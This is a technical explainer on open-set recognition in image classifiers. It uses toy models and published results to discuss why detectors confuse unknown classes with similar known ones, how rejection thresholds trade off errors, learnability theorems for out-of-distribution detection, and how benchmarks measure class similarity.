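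These examples were selected to show the advantage of the paper's own method, so they don't show how often a detector labels a goat as a cow. The paper does report how many unknown objects got a known label in total. Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, mislabeled 15,118 unknown objects with 20 unknown classes, 23,391 with 40 and 25,472 with 60. The number of images containing unknown classes rose from 5,000 to 10,000 and then 15,000, so tripling both the unknown classes and their images increased the errors by only 68%. The paper grouped the classes by meaning before adding them, so the later groups may have resembled the known classes less, but they may also have had fewer objects per image.

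### The aircraft after "aeroplane" joins the known classes

We can add an aeroplane class to the earlier example of bird, dog and car, with weights of 2 for wings, 2 for sky and 3 for engines. If the aircraft's engines are clearly visible, its aeroplane logit is 1.8 + 2 + 3 = 6.8. The bird logit is still 4.7, so the classifier correctly labels the image "aeroplane", with an MSP of 0.89.

The aircraft is now a known object, so calling it a bird would be a misidentification and lower closed-set accuracy. As with the bighorn and the ox, the network now also has to learn features during training that separate the two classes, perhaps beaks or engines.

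*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) describes how networks confuse planes and birds on CIFAR-10, where both are known classes. The planes that caused the least confusion showed wings and a tail, and the birds showed a beak and claws. The misclassified images mostly lacked their own class's features and contained cues associated with another class. When the class's own features were clear, the networks could classify an image correctly despite misleading cues.

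Classifiers still confuse some similar classes even when they are trained with labels for both. A small network built as a teaching example in *Deep Learning* (2018) labeled 39 of the 1,000 bird images in CIFAR-10's test set as airplanes. A second version, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did so for 51. Modern networks make far fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10, so these results are more useful for showing which classes the network confused than how often it confused them.

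Adding a class can also fix an error in object detection. In *Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery* (2022), a detector split the pizzas in its test photographs into two new categories. After training with pizza labels, it identified every pizza correctly. But in another example, the detector correctly grouped some unlabelled objects into a new category, then failed to detect them once their class was known.

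Unknown objects can also resemble the new class. A hang glider with wings and sky features of 1 and an engine feature of 0 has a bird logit of 5 and an aeroplane logit of 4, so the classifier calls it a bird with an MSP of 0.72. If retraining lowers the bird weights for wings and sky, the classifier may call the hang glider an aeroplane instead. Labelling aircraft removes one unknown class, but kites, drones and balloons are still unknown.

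### Shared shape and background

Aircraft and birds look alike, but they share no category narrower than something like "things that fly". In the toy model, the shape of the aircraft's wings contributes 2.7 of its 4.7 points, and the sky behind it contributes the other 2.

The result depends partly on the sky behind the aircraft. When the same aircraft is on a runway, with no sky behind it and its wheels fully visible, its bird logit falls to 2.7, its car logit rises to 4, and the classifier labels it a car with an MSP of 0.77.

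Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, give a real example in which aircraft are instead a known class, called "flight". They trained classifiers on ten classes of a 30-class subset of ImageNet and used the other 20 as unknowns. Their own method represents each known class with a small network that reconstructs its features. For both this method and a plain classifier, they took the unknown images that were classified as "flight" and picked the six with the highest familiarity scores.

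Sailboats caused the most confusion, and Huang and colleagues suggest that similar backgrounds and textures were the reason. A sail may also look something like a wing. Both classifiers made these errors despite high overall AUROCs of 93.5% and 95.3%. Six images per classifier can't show how many sailboats were accepted as a known class.

They also picked the six real aircraft with the lowest scores. For their own method, these were mainly distant aircraft that took up little of the picture. The plain classifier also gave low scores to aircraft photographed from too close. These aircraft are real counterparts of the perched bird because they are known objects whose usual features are small or out of frame.

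Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of the background in *BackMix*. They expected that a network would tend to give an unknown object on a familiar background the label that usually goes with that background, such as "car" for a road or "fish" for water. From COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, they took 12 classes as known and 6 as unknown. They trained one network on the original photographs and another on copies in which they had cut out each known object and placed it on the background of a random other image.

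The table gives AUROC in percent, with MSP as the familiarity score. iNaturalist is a collection of nature photographs that has little in common with the 12 known classes.

| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown objects in their original photographs | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Known objects on swapped backgrounds, unknown objects in their original photographs | 59.0 | 83.6 |
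| All backgrounds erased | 64.7 | 81.0 |
| Known objects in their original photographs, unknown images from iNaturalist | 74.9 | 85.6 |

The first network depended on backgrounds. Moving the known objects to unrelated scenes lowered its AUROC from 67.2% to 59.0% and its closed-set accuracy from 80.1% to 69.3%. The drop came from the known objects, which looked less familiar without their usual surroundings.

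The second network's high score, 83.6%, is hard to interpret because the known test images were cut-and-paste composites, like its training images, while the unknown images were ordinary photographs. The network may have partly separated composites from photographs. The first row doesn't have this problem, and there the gain was only 2.3 points, while closed-set accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Against iNaturalist, the gain was 10.7 points.

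This suggests that breaking the link between objects and backgrounds helps most when the unknown objects have little in common with the known ones. For the six COCO classes, most of the difficulty remained after the swap and probably came from the objects themselves. None of these tests put unknown objects on backgrounds from known classes, which would be the closest match to an aircraft photographed against the kind of sky usually seen behind birds.

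Erasing the background does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues also trained a network only on images of objects against a plain grey background, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 17.9%.

### Shared function

An aircraft and a truck are similar in meaning because both carry people and goods, but a photograph does not show that function directly. A classifier trained only on labelled images can respond to this similarity only through visible features that often accompany transport, such as metal, windows, wheels or tarmac. The toy aircraft on the runway was classified as a car because of its wheels. An aircraft on skis would have the same function but would not activate the wheel feature.

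The confusion counts in *Deep Learning* fit this view. Its first network wrongly labelled 42 ships, 39 birds, 21 automobiles and, by subtraction, about 24 trucks as "airplane". The dropout version did the same with 51 birds, 41 ships, 10 automobiles and about 18 trucks. If a shared function caused most of these errors, automobiles and trucks should each have outnumbered birds, but neither did in either version. Ships are also a form of transport, but they often appear with open sky and a flat expanse of blue around them, as airplanes do, so their count doesn't favor either explanation. The network had learned to separate all of these classes, so the counts for unknown objects could differ.

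Huang and colleagues found that some of the six unknown images their plain classifier most confidently labelled "flight" showed tanks. They had not expected this confusion and warned that such mistakes could be serious in practice. The tank pictures may have shared features such as grey metal or open ground with pictures of military aircraft, but this is a guess, because nobody tested which features caused the error.

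In many published examples, the unknown class resembles a known class in both function and appearance. Bendale and Boult show an unknown subway train that both an ordinary softmax classifier and their own open-set method labelled "streetcar". They considered such errors inevitable when related categories differ in name but hardly in meaning or appearance. Both vehicles run on rails and carry passengers, and both have long bodies and rows of windows.

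In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations*, the compared methods labelled an unknown bed "sofa", and another example shows a bed labelled "dining table" and a toilet labelled "chair". The paper attributes these mistakes to semantic similarity. But visual similarity explains them equally well, because a bed and a sofa both have cushions and a low, wide outline, a bed and a table both have a large flat surface, and a toilet has a seat and often a back, like a chair.

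Separating the two explanations requires some unknown classes that share the known classes' function but not their appearance, and others that share their appearance but not their function. Sun and Dong describe two tests that come close. In both, the known classes are 50 types of aircraft. The unknown images show 200 species of bird in one test and 196 models of car in the other. If shape matters more than function, a classifier should mistake more birds than cars for aircraft. The comparison would still be imperfect, because many of the birds may be perched and photographers framed their subjects differently in the three collections.

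### Shared body plan and category

Goats and dogs are both four-legged mammals with fur. They share a body plan and a category, so when a network mistakes a goat for a dog, we can't tell which similarity caused the mistake. The simplest explanation is that the network responds to legs and fur, and that animals in the same category tend to have similar bodies.

The aircraft–bird and goat–dog errors are illustrations, but a few experiments report very similar errors. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) trained a network on only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 and then gave it images from the other eight classes. The network could not reject any image, and it labelled 72.5% of the horses "dog", as expected from the toy model.

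The rest of that result fits this explanation less well. The network labelled most images from every other class "cat", including deer, which have four legs and fur like horses, and it gave the same label to every image of random noise. "Cat" seems to have been the network's default label for anything without strong dog features.

A classifier might also label an aircraft "bird" without responding to its wings, if "bird" is its default answer for unfamiliar images. In the same paper, a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes labelled nearly all the random noise "bird", and this also happened with new starting weights and a different network design. The paper discusses a bias in the bird photographs as one possible cause. An experimenter could test for a default answer by hiding the aircraft's wings or replacing the sky, and checking whether the label changes.

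With all ten classes known, the images that the dropout network in *Deep Learning* wrongly labelled "dog" included 135 cats, the largest group, 45 birds, 29 horses and 10 deer. Horses also outnumbered deer in the cat-and-dog network. But there were more birds than horses and deer combined, and birds have neither four legs nor fur, so body plan can explain at most part of the pattern.

How much of the animal is visible also matters. *S2OSC* (2020) describes a method that learns from labelled images of known classes and unlabelled images that may contain a new class. In one example, the known classes were airplane, cat, deer, automobile and truck, and the unknown class was dog. The dogs that the method identified most clearly as new usually appeared in full. The images it missed often showed only a dog's head or were unclear, and it also selected a few images of cats as new.

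A close-up would have the opposite effect on the toy goat. With its legs out of frame, its dog logit falls from 5.0 to 3.0, so a threshold of 3.9, the perched bird's logit, now rejects it. The most confusing view depends on the pair of animals. A goat's body looks more like a dog's than its head does, but a close-up of a dog's head may look more like a cat than a view of the whole dog would.

In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from animal images, mostly taken by wildlife cameras. One classifier had 10 known classes of African animals, including elephant, buffalo, lion and wildebeest. Another had 18 from Sweden, including cattle, deer, horse and moose. The unknown animals were mainly African species such as zebra, giraffe, gazelle and impala, which Huo and colleagues chose because they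 resemble known classes.

The study lists several kinds of resemblance. A giraffe's spots can look like a leopard's in some light, an impala may have the silhouette or pose of another known animal, and zebras share a habitat with many species. Habitat probably had less effect than it would in full photographs, because a detector had cropped the images around each animal. These resemblances are reasons to expect confusion, but the study does not report which unknown animals got which labels.

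Its totals still allow a comparison between two classifiers with different known classes, tested on nearly the same unknown animals. With MSP, AUROC was 93.1% for the African classifier and 91.2% for the Swedish one. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the African classifier accepted 19.2% of the unknown images and the Swedish one accepted 28.9%.

Huo and colleagues conclude that the Swedish test was easier because its unknown animals came from another continent. The best score on the Swedish test was indeed higher (97.8% against 94.2% on the African test), but six of the nine scores they compared did better on the African test, possibly because the known classes in the Swedish test include horse and deer, which resemble the unknown zebra and gazelle. The two classifiers also had different numbers of classes and very different training images (more than 40% of the Swedish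 images showed cattle), so the effect of which classes were known can't be separated from these other differences.

Rejecting unknown animals also reduced accuracy more for some known animals than for others. In the African test, using MSP for this reduced accuracy on buffalo from 86.4% to 58.3% and on rhinos from 88.8% to 64.7%, but on canines only from 99.1% to 93.2%.

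## Why no rejection threshold separates classes that overlap

In the African wildlife test, rejecting unknown animals also meant rejecting many real buffalo, because those buffalo had equally low familiarity scores. But limiting open-space risk, the oldest formal remedy in open-set recognition, mainly guards against inputs far from the known classes.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues describe a classifier for one known class by a function f(x), which is 1 where the classifier assigns that class and 0 elsewhere. Open-space risk is then

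R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

O is the part of the labelled region far from the training examples, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples.

Suppose there is only one feature, the training dogs have values between 4 and 6, and anything more than 1 unit outside that range counts as open space. A support vector machine with its boundary at 3 labels everything above 3 "dog". If S ends at 103, the labelled region is 100 units long and 96 of them (from 7 to 103) are open space, so the risk is 96%. Scheirer and colleagues' classifier adds a second boundary. If it is at 7, the risk falls to zero and the classifier rejects a teapot with a value of 40, but it still accepts a goat with a value of 5.

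Moving the boundaries inwards excludes this goat only if the classifier also rejects the most typical dogs. A goat at 6.5, just beside the training dogs, is easier to exclude. A boundary at 6 would do it, but would also exclude any new dog slightly outside the training range.

The formula has no term for where the unknown classes are. Scheirer and colleagues justify it by the principle of indifference, which treats every label as equally likely far from the training data because there is no reason to prefer one to another. Close to the training examples of dogs, there is good reason to prefer "dog", even if goats have the same feature values. They considered defining open space as everything outside the known class, but finding that region is the recognition problem itself.

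Later methods extended the guarantee to other classifiers. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) considers scores that decrease with distance from the training data. A threshold on such a score, or on any sum of such scores with non-negative weights, limits the labelled region. For several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) combines the open space assigned to each class.

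Bendale and Boult proved that their deep-network method, OpenMax, has bounded open-space risk. They also reported that it rejects unrelated images and "fooling" images made to trick a network. The bound doesn't cover the unknown shark that OpenMax may accept, because the network's response to the shark lies outside the open space.

### What a threshold costs

A simple model shows how much overlap matters. Suppose the familiarity scores of known images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and those of unknown images follow the same curve with a mean that is lower by d. The difference between a random known score and a random unknown score is then normal with mean d and variance 2, so

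AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. To accept 95% of known images, an operator sets the threshold 1.645 below their mean. The share of unknown images above this threshold is

Φ(1.645 − d)

The last column of the table shows the cost of a stricter threshold, one that lets in only 10% of unknown images.

| Distance d between the means | AUROC | Unknown images accepted when 95% of known images are accepted | Known images rejected when 10% of unknown images are accepted |
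|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 61% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 4% |

With an AUROC of 76%, which may look moderately useful, the operator must either accept three quarters of the unknown images or reject most of the known ones. Accepting only 1% of unknown images would mean rejecting 91% of known images at d = 1 and 25% at d = 3.

No other rule based on the same score can do better than a threshold. If s is the score measured from the mean of the unknown images, a known image is exp(ds − d²/2) times as likely as an unknown image to have that score. This ratio always increases with s, so the best rule is to accept everything above some threshold. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, the best threshold is halfway between the means, and the share of wrong decisions is Φ(−d/2), or 31% at d = 1 and 7% at d = 3. Taking the logarithm of the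 score, or converting it into a well-calibrated probability, keeps the images in the same order, so these trade-offs don't change.

Real scores rarely follow normal curves, so a model that assumes they do is only a rough guide to the false-positive rate for a given AUROC. In the African wildlife test, MSP had an AUROC of 93.1%. For that AUROC, the model predicts that a threshold accepting 95% of known images would also accept 33% of unknown images, but the measured rate was 19.2%.

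### Ambiguous images and discarded differences

Classes can overlap in the photographs themselves. At dusk and from a distance, a dog and a goat may both appear as dark four-legged shapes a few pixels high. Suppose a camera records 100 such shapes, 60 of them dogs (a known class) and 40 goats (an unknown class), and nothing in the images distinguishes them. Accepting them all produces 40 false acceptances, and rejecting them all produces 60 false rejections. No feature computed from these images can reduce the expected number of errors below 40, but a sharper camera or a second photograph could help.

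In a clear photograph, the goat's horns and beard are visible, but the network may have discarded them. If its only features are fur and four legs, clear photographs of a dog and a goat both have the feature vector (1, 1), so any score computed from that vector is the same for both. Better features can remove this kind of overlap. For example, adding a horn feature changes the vectors to (1, 1, 0) for the dog and (1, 1, 1) for the goat, which a score can separate.

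An experimenter can check for the second kind by training a new classifier with labels for both dogs and goats. If it can tell the two animals apart in new photographs, the difference was visible. If it can't, the photographs may be ambiguous, or the classifier may be too weak.

In Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 experiment, extra training classes raised AUROC without any change to the test images, so ambiguous images can't explain the overlap that the extra classes removed. Known and unknown classes can also differ in their features but not in their scores, as in Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis, and a different score may then be enough to separate them.

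### Label blindness

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) studied an extreme case of discarded information. Some networks learn features without class labels by solving a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Yang and colleagues proved that if the substitute task is unrelated to the labels, the features can contain no information about the labels.

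Their proof divides an image x into two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The substitute task y₁ depends only on x₁, while the labels depend only on x₂. The network's representation z minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the value of doing the task well. The first term penalises everything the representation stores, and the second rewards what it stores about the task.

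Suppose a model is trained on photographs of four people, each equally likely to look happy or angry, and its substitute task is to recognise the person. Storing the person's identity takes 2 bits and gives a loss of 2 − 2β. Storing the expression too brings the total to 3 bits without helping with the task, so the loss rises to 3 − 2β. The representation with the lowest loss therefore omits the expression. If the known class is "happy" and the unknown class is "angry", no detector built on that representation can do better than chance, although a human viewer could tell the happy photographs from the angry ones. Training on only the happy faces doesn't help, because a happy expression doesn't indicate who the person is.

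Yang and colleagues call this label blindness. They also use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of information about the label, because real features are rarely completely independent of the labels. With two equally likely labels, the error rate is 50% if the features carry 0 bits of information about the label, and still at least 32% if they carry 0.1 bits.

The theorem requires exact independence and a network that compresses its input as far as the loss allows, which is a strong assumption about real training. It also covers only training without labels, so it does not apply directly to a classifier trained on labelled birds, dogs and frogs. But such a classifier can also discard differences that its training doesn't reward.

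Yang and colleagues proposed the adjacent benchmark to test for label blindness. They randomly hold out a quarter of the classes in one dataset as unknown, train on the rest, and repeat this with different random splits. Known and unknown images therefore come from the same dataset and may differ only in the detail that defines the label. In the facial-expression test, for example, the same face could appear with a known expression and an unknown one.

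They used seven facial expressions, 196 kinds of car distinguished by make, model and year, and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three splits. The second and third methods score an image by its Mahalanobis distance from the training images. The diffusion method hides parts of an image, redraws them and measures the difference from the original. CLIPN is pretrained on captioned images, and its row gives results for the scoring rule that worked best on cars and food.

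| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Matching altered copies (SimCLR) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Predicting rotation | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

The methods trained without labels performed close to chance on faces and cars. SimCLR did somewhat better on food, and Yang and colleagues report decent results for it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look less alike. CLIPN's pretraining captions often named the make and model of a car, but an image captioned "angry" might show a fist instead of a face. CLIPN's best scoring rule on faces reached only 58.7%.

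Training with labels helped, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the classifier still accepted 88.2% of unknown faces, 88.8% of unknown cars and 81.1% of unknown food. The normal model underestimates the error for food, predicting about 70% at the same AUROC.

The experiment can't show how much of the remaining overlap came from the images rather than the networks' features. The classifier trained with labels outperformed SimCLR, which suggests that SimCLR's features had lost visible information. But people may disagree about whether a face shows fear or surprise, and both networks received images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, which can erase the details that distinguish two model years of a car. CLIPN's higher score on cars suggests that the classifier's features also contributed to the overlap, unless CLIPN used larger images.

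Yang and colleagues also argue that almost no real system can rule out overlapping unknown data. Their theorem shows that a finite random training sample always has some chance of missing a label that appears later. They add that a dataset of diseases collected today can't include future diseases. Both points show that unknown classes will appear, but not that they will overlap with the known ones, since a new disease might have symptoms unlike any in the dataset.

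### Overlap in uncertainty scores

Another possible remedy is to measure how stable a prediction is. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, add random noise to a trained network's parameters several times and average the predictions. They then convert each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)) and use the distance between the average and original predictions as the uncertainty score. For example, if the original prediction for two classes is 0.9 and 0.1 and the average is 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 1.91.

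Known inputs usually get the higher uncertainty, which may be surprising. Zhao and colleagues explain that noise disrupts the structure the network learned from the known classes, while its effects on unknown inputs tend to average out. They therefore reject inputs whose uncertainty is at or below a threshold.

The scores of the known and unknown classes overlapped when the classes themselves did, and were clearly different otherwise. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA, rather than on the usual image collections, so the size of the effect may differ for photographs.

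They attribute the loss to the overlapping classes, not to a flaw in the uncertainty estimate. Their plots are consistent with this, but can't show whether the inputs were ambiguous or the network had discarded a difference between them, because the same network produced every score. Zhao and colleagues train two more classifiers to separate the remaining inputs, using test inputs already flagged as unknown as examples of the unknown classes. These classifiers get extra information from the test data, which a fixed threshold doesn't use.

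### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask more generally whether any algorithm trained only on known classes can learn to reject unknown ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, they call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest error possible for a given family of classifiers. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. The lowest possible error may be above zero.

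Known and unknown data overlap, in their definition, if there is a region of non-zero size or probability where both can occur. For example, let dogs be spread evenly over feature values from 0 to 2 and goats over values from 1 to 3. Half of each group then lies between 1 and 2. A classifier can accept that region or reject it:

- accepting it means accepting half of the goats
- rejecting it means rejecting half of the dogs

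If 1% of the test animals are goats, the first rule is wrong on 0.5% of all animals and the second on 49.5%. If 99% are goats, the two error rates swap. The training set contains only dogs and looks the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use it to choose the better rule.

Fang and colleagues prove this more generally. Detection is not learnable if even one possible case has overlap, the proportion of unknown data can take any value, and the family includes some classifiers that come arbitrarily close to getting every known example right and some that come arbitrarily close to rejecting every unknown one. For fully connected networks and for scores such as MSP, they prove that overlap is enough to rule out learning when there is one known class and the proportion can vary. With several known classes, they conjecture that learning may be possible in special cases.

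AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of unknown data, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for it. The best ranking depends on where the unknown data lie. If the unknown animals resemble small dogs, for example, small dogs should get the lowest scores, but the training set doesn't show whether the unknown animals resemble small dogs or large ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the algorithm knows the proportion of unknown data. Detection can then be learnable despite overlap, but "learnable" means only that the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error. If half of the animals in the example are goats, the lowest possible error is 25%, and an algorithm that reaches it counts as successful.

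Even when known and unknown classes don't overlap, no algorithm is guaranteed to separate them. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of classifiers with limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove it for families with no such limit. Any finite set of dog images leaves infinitely many places between them where an unknown class could be, so an algorithm that guards against every possibility has to reject almost everything it hasn't seen, including most new dogs. If the share of unknown data is α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap, which is 25% when α is one half.

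Proving that detection is learnable requires stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is learnable if the known and unknown data are always more than some distance τ apart and the algorithm knows τ. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a training example without accepting an unknown object. As the training set grows, these accepted regions cover more of the known data. The number of examples needed may vary with the known class, but it has a fixed limit if the region occupied by the known data has a known maximum size.

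This result applies to distant unknowns, such as natural photographs given to a handwritten-digit classifier. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for data with a minimum gap, if the family of classifiers is suitable and the feature space is bounded and closed. They call the theory of near unknowns an open question because some of those tasks may involve overlap.

Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer that question. They show that detection is still learnable without a fixed gap if the known and unknown data don't overlap, the density of one of them changes smoothly, and the algorithm is given a limit on how fast that density changes. A smooth density can't jump from zero to a high value, so few images from that distribution can lie very close to images from the other.

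Nobody can verify these conditions for an unknown class before seeing any of its images. The conditions also have to hold in the space where the detector works. Even if no dog photograph is identical to a goat photograph, an encoder without a horn feature can give a dog and a goat the same feature vector.

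## How similarity is measured and how far performance falls

A theorem can show that overlap makes errors unavoidable, but not how much two real classes overlap, so researchers estimate how far performance falls by experiment. They choose a measure of similarity, use it to sort unknown classes into easier and harder groups, and compare how well a classifier rejects each group. The result depends on the measure, and the three in common use give different results for aircraft and birds.

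### Path distance in WordNet

WordNet is a database of English words in which "is a" links join each meaning to a broader one. An elephant is a placental, a placental is a mammal, and so on up to "animal" and beyond. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so a researcher can look up how any two of them are related. A much simplified version of the tree has these branches:

- physical entity → organism → animal → vertebrate → bird
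- physical entity → organism → animal → vertebrate → mammal → dog, goat
- physical entity → artifact → vehicle → aircraft

Path distance is the number of links on the shortest route between two classes. The route from goat to dog goes up to "mammal" and back down, which is 2 links. The route from goat to bird has 3 links. The route from aircraft to bird goes up three links to "physical entity" and down four, for a total of 7. By this measure, a goat resembles a bird much more than an aircraft does.

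A link also represents a larger difference in some parts of the tree than in others. If a fuller tree divides dogs into hunting dogs and working dogs, and then into breeds, two breeds from different groups are 4 links apart, twice the distance between goat and dog.

### Shared attributes

A second measure compares lists of visible attributes. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has photographs of 200 bird species, and each photograph is labelled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. A matrix M has one row per species and one column per attribute, and each entry is the share of that species' photographs that show the attribute. Most entries are fractions because the bill may be out of view or because young and old birds of the same species look different.

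Vaze and colleagues compare two species i and j by the cosine between their rows:

S_ij = (m_i · m_j) / (‖m_i‖ ‖m_j‖)

The result is 1 if the two rows have the same proportions and 0 if the species share no attributes. Here is a made-up example with three attributes instead of 312.

| Species | Hooked bill | Yellow breast | Black wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Known B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
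| Unknown X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unknown Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Every row has length one, so the cosine is the sum of the products. The cosine of X and A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the cosine of X and B is 0. Y has a cosine of 0.36 with A and 0.80 with B. Vaze and colleagues rate an unknown species by its similarity to the *most* similar known species. This gives 0.96 for X and 0.80 for Y, so X should be harder to reject.

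Although this is called semantic similarity, it mostly captures visual features, which helps predict a classifier's mistakes. The drawback is that the score depends on which attributes are listed. Suppose a bird has wings and feathers, an aircraft has wings and an engine, and a dog has four legs and fur. The cosine similarity is 0.50 for aircraft and bird and 0 for dog and bird. Adding "eyes" and "mouth" to the list lowers the score to 0.35 for aircraft and bird and raises it to 0.50 for dog and bird.

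### Distance in a network's features

The remaining measure uses a trained network. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, describe the version inside OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's open-set method. It averages the feature vectors of the correctly classified training images of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and then computes the cosine distance from an image's feature vector z to that mean:

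d = 1 − cos(z, μ_c)

The implementation also multiplies d by a constant. The earlier toy aircraft has feature values of 0.9 for wings, 1 for sky and 0.2 for wheels. If the average bird has 0.8 for wings, 0.6 for sky and 0.9 for beak, the cosine between them is 1.32 / (1.36 × 1.35) = 0.72, so the distance is 0.28. If the average dog has 0.9 for legs, fur and dog face, its cosine with the toy goat is 0.92, so the distance is 0.08.

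The table compares the measures on three pairs. The attribute list for it is wings, feathers, engine, four legs, fur and horns.

| Pair | Path distance (links) | Attribute cosine | Feature cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goat and dog | 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Goat and bird | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft and bird | 7 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

All three measures rank goat and dog as the most similar pair. They differ on aircraft and bird, which are the least similar pair by path distance in the tree but clearly more similar than goat and bird by attributes or features. If birds were a known class and a researcher sorted unknown classes by path distance, aircraft would go into the easy group, but the classifier would still label them "bird".

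Feature distance is in a sense the best predictor of errors, because the classifier computes its logits from the same features, but this also makes it a poor basis for a test. If a researcher picks unknown images that lie close to the dogs in one network's feature space, it is to be expected that this network accepts many of them. Distances also differ between networks, so which classes count as "hard" would depend on the network used to measure them. WordNet and attribute labels at least exist before anyone trains a classifier.

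### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark from four image collections, each divided into known classes and groups of unknown classes graded by difficulty. Three of the collections each cover a single kind of object. For CUB, they used 100 species as known classes, ranked the unknown species by the attribute cosine above, and divided them into 32 Easy, 34 Medium and 34 Hard species. To choose the known species, they drew a million random sets and kept the one that gave the hardest unknown groups. They judged hardness by attributes rather than by a classifier's errors, so this choice did not by itself guarantee that classifiers would do worse on the harder groups.

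FGVC-Aircraft labels photographs of aircraft by manufacturer, family and variant. Suppose the Airbus A330-200 is a known variant. An unknown A330-300 is Hard because it belongs to the same family. An unknown variant of the A320 is Medium if it shares a manufacturer, but not a family, with a known variant. An unknown Boeing is Easy if no known variant is made by Boeing.

In Stanford Cars, each class name gives the car's make, model, type and year. Hard classes differ from a known class only in year, Medium classes differ in type and year, and Easy classes share only the make. Vaze and colleagues found this split the most difficult to define, because the order of words in a car's name doesn't necessarily match how different the cars look. They merged Medium and Hard for cars from the start, and for the main results they also merged them in the other two collections.

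The fourth collection is ImageNet. Its usual 1,000 classes are treated as known, and two groups of 1,000 other classes, Easy and Hard, are treated as unknown. The table gives the results for both groups, in percent, for a ResNet-50 network with the maximum logit score (MLS).

| Collection | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard | OSCR, Easy | OSCR, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 73.1 |
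| FGVC-Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

With MLS, AUROC fell by 9.0 points for birds, 8.4 for aircraft and 5.9 for ImageNet. A purpose-built open-set method tested alongside it lost 8.0, 9.3 and 5.3 points, so the drop isn't specific to MLS. For cars, the area under the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve fell from 92.2% to 81.1% with MLS, the largest OSCR drop of the four datasets.

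A nine-point drop in AUROC can mean many more false acceptances. Under the normal model of scores from the previous section, a threshold that accepts 95% of known birds also accepts about 48% of unknown ones when AUROC is 88.3%, and about 69% when it is 79.3%. These figures are a rough guide.

The merged figures also hide the worst cases. Vaze and colleagues give separate results for the three groups only as average precision. This measure ranks images from least to most familiar and averages, along the ranking, the share of images flagged so far that are really unknown. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of unknown images in the test. On CUB, MLS reached 67.1% for Easy species, 58.2% for Medium and 47.2% for Hard. Unknown images made up 24% to 26% of each test, so the decline reflects the species rather than the proportion of unknown images.

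For aircraft, average precision fell further, from 69.2% for Easy variants to 39.6% for Hard ones. Part of that fall occurred because unknown images made up 29% of the Easy test but only 21% of the Hard test. A smaller share of unknown images lowers average precision even if the classifier ranks Easy and Hard unknowns equally well.

### Distance to one class or to all of them

The ImageNet split uses a different rule from the CUB split. For each candidate unknown class u, Vaze and colleagues add up the path distances to every known class k:

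D(u) = Σ_k d(u, k)

They then sort the candidates by D and take the Hard group from those with low totals.

Adding up the distances to all known classes can rank the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose there are ten known classes. One unknown class is at distance 2 from its sibling among them and at distance 14 from the other nine, so its total is 2 + 9 × 14 = 128. Another is at distance 10 from all ten, so its total is 100. The second counts as harder because its total is lower, even though it has no close relative among the known classes. But resembling one known class is enough for an unknown object to be accepted, so the first class should be more likely to be accepted by mistake.

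The three-attribute bird example shows the same reversal. Species X has a similarity of 0.96 to its closest known species, compared with 0.80 for Y, so X is harder by that measure. If similarity were averaged over both known species, X would score 0.48 and Y 0.58, and Y would count as harder.

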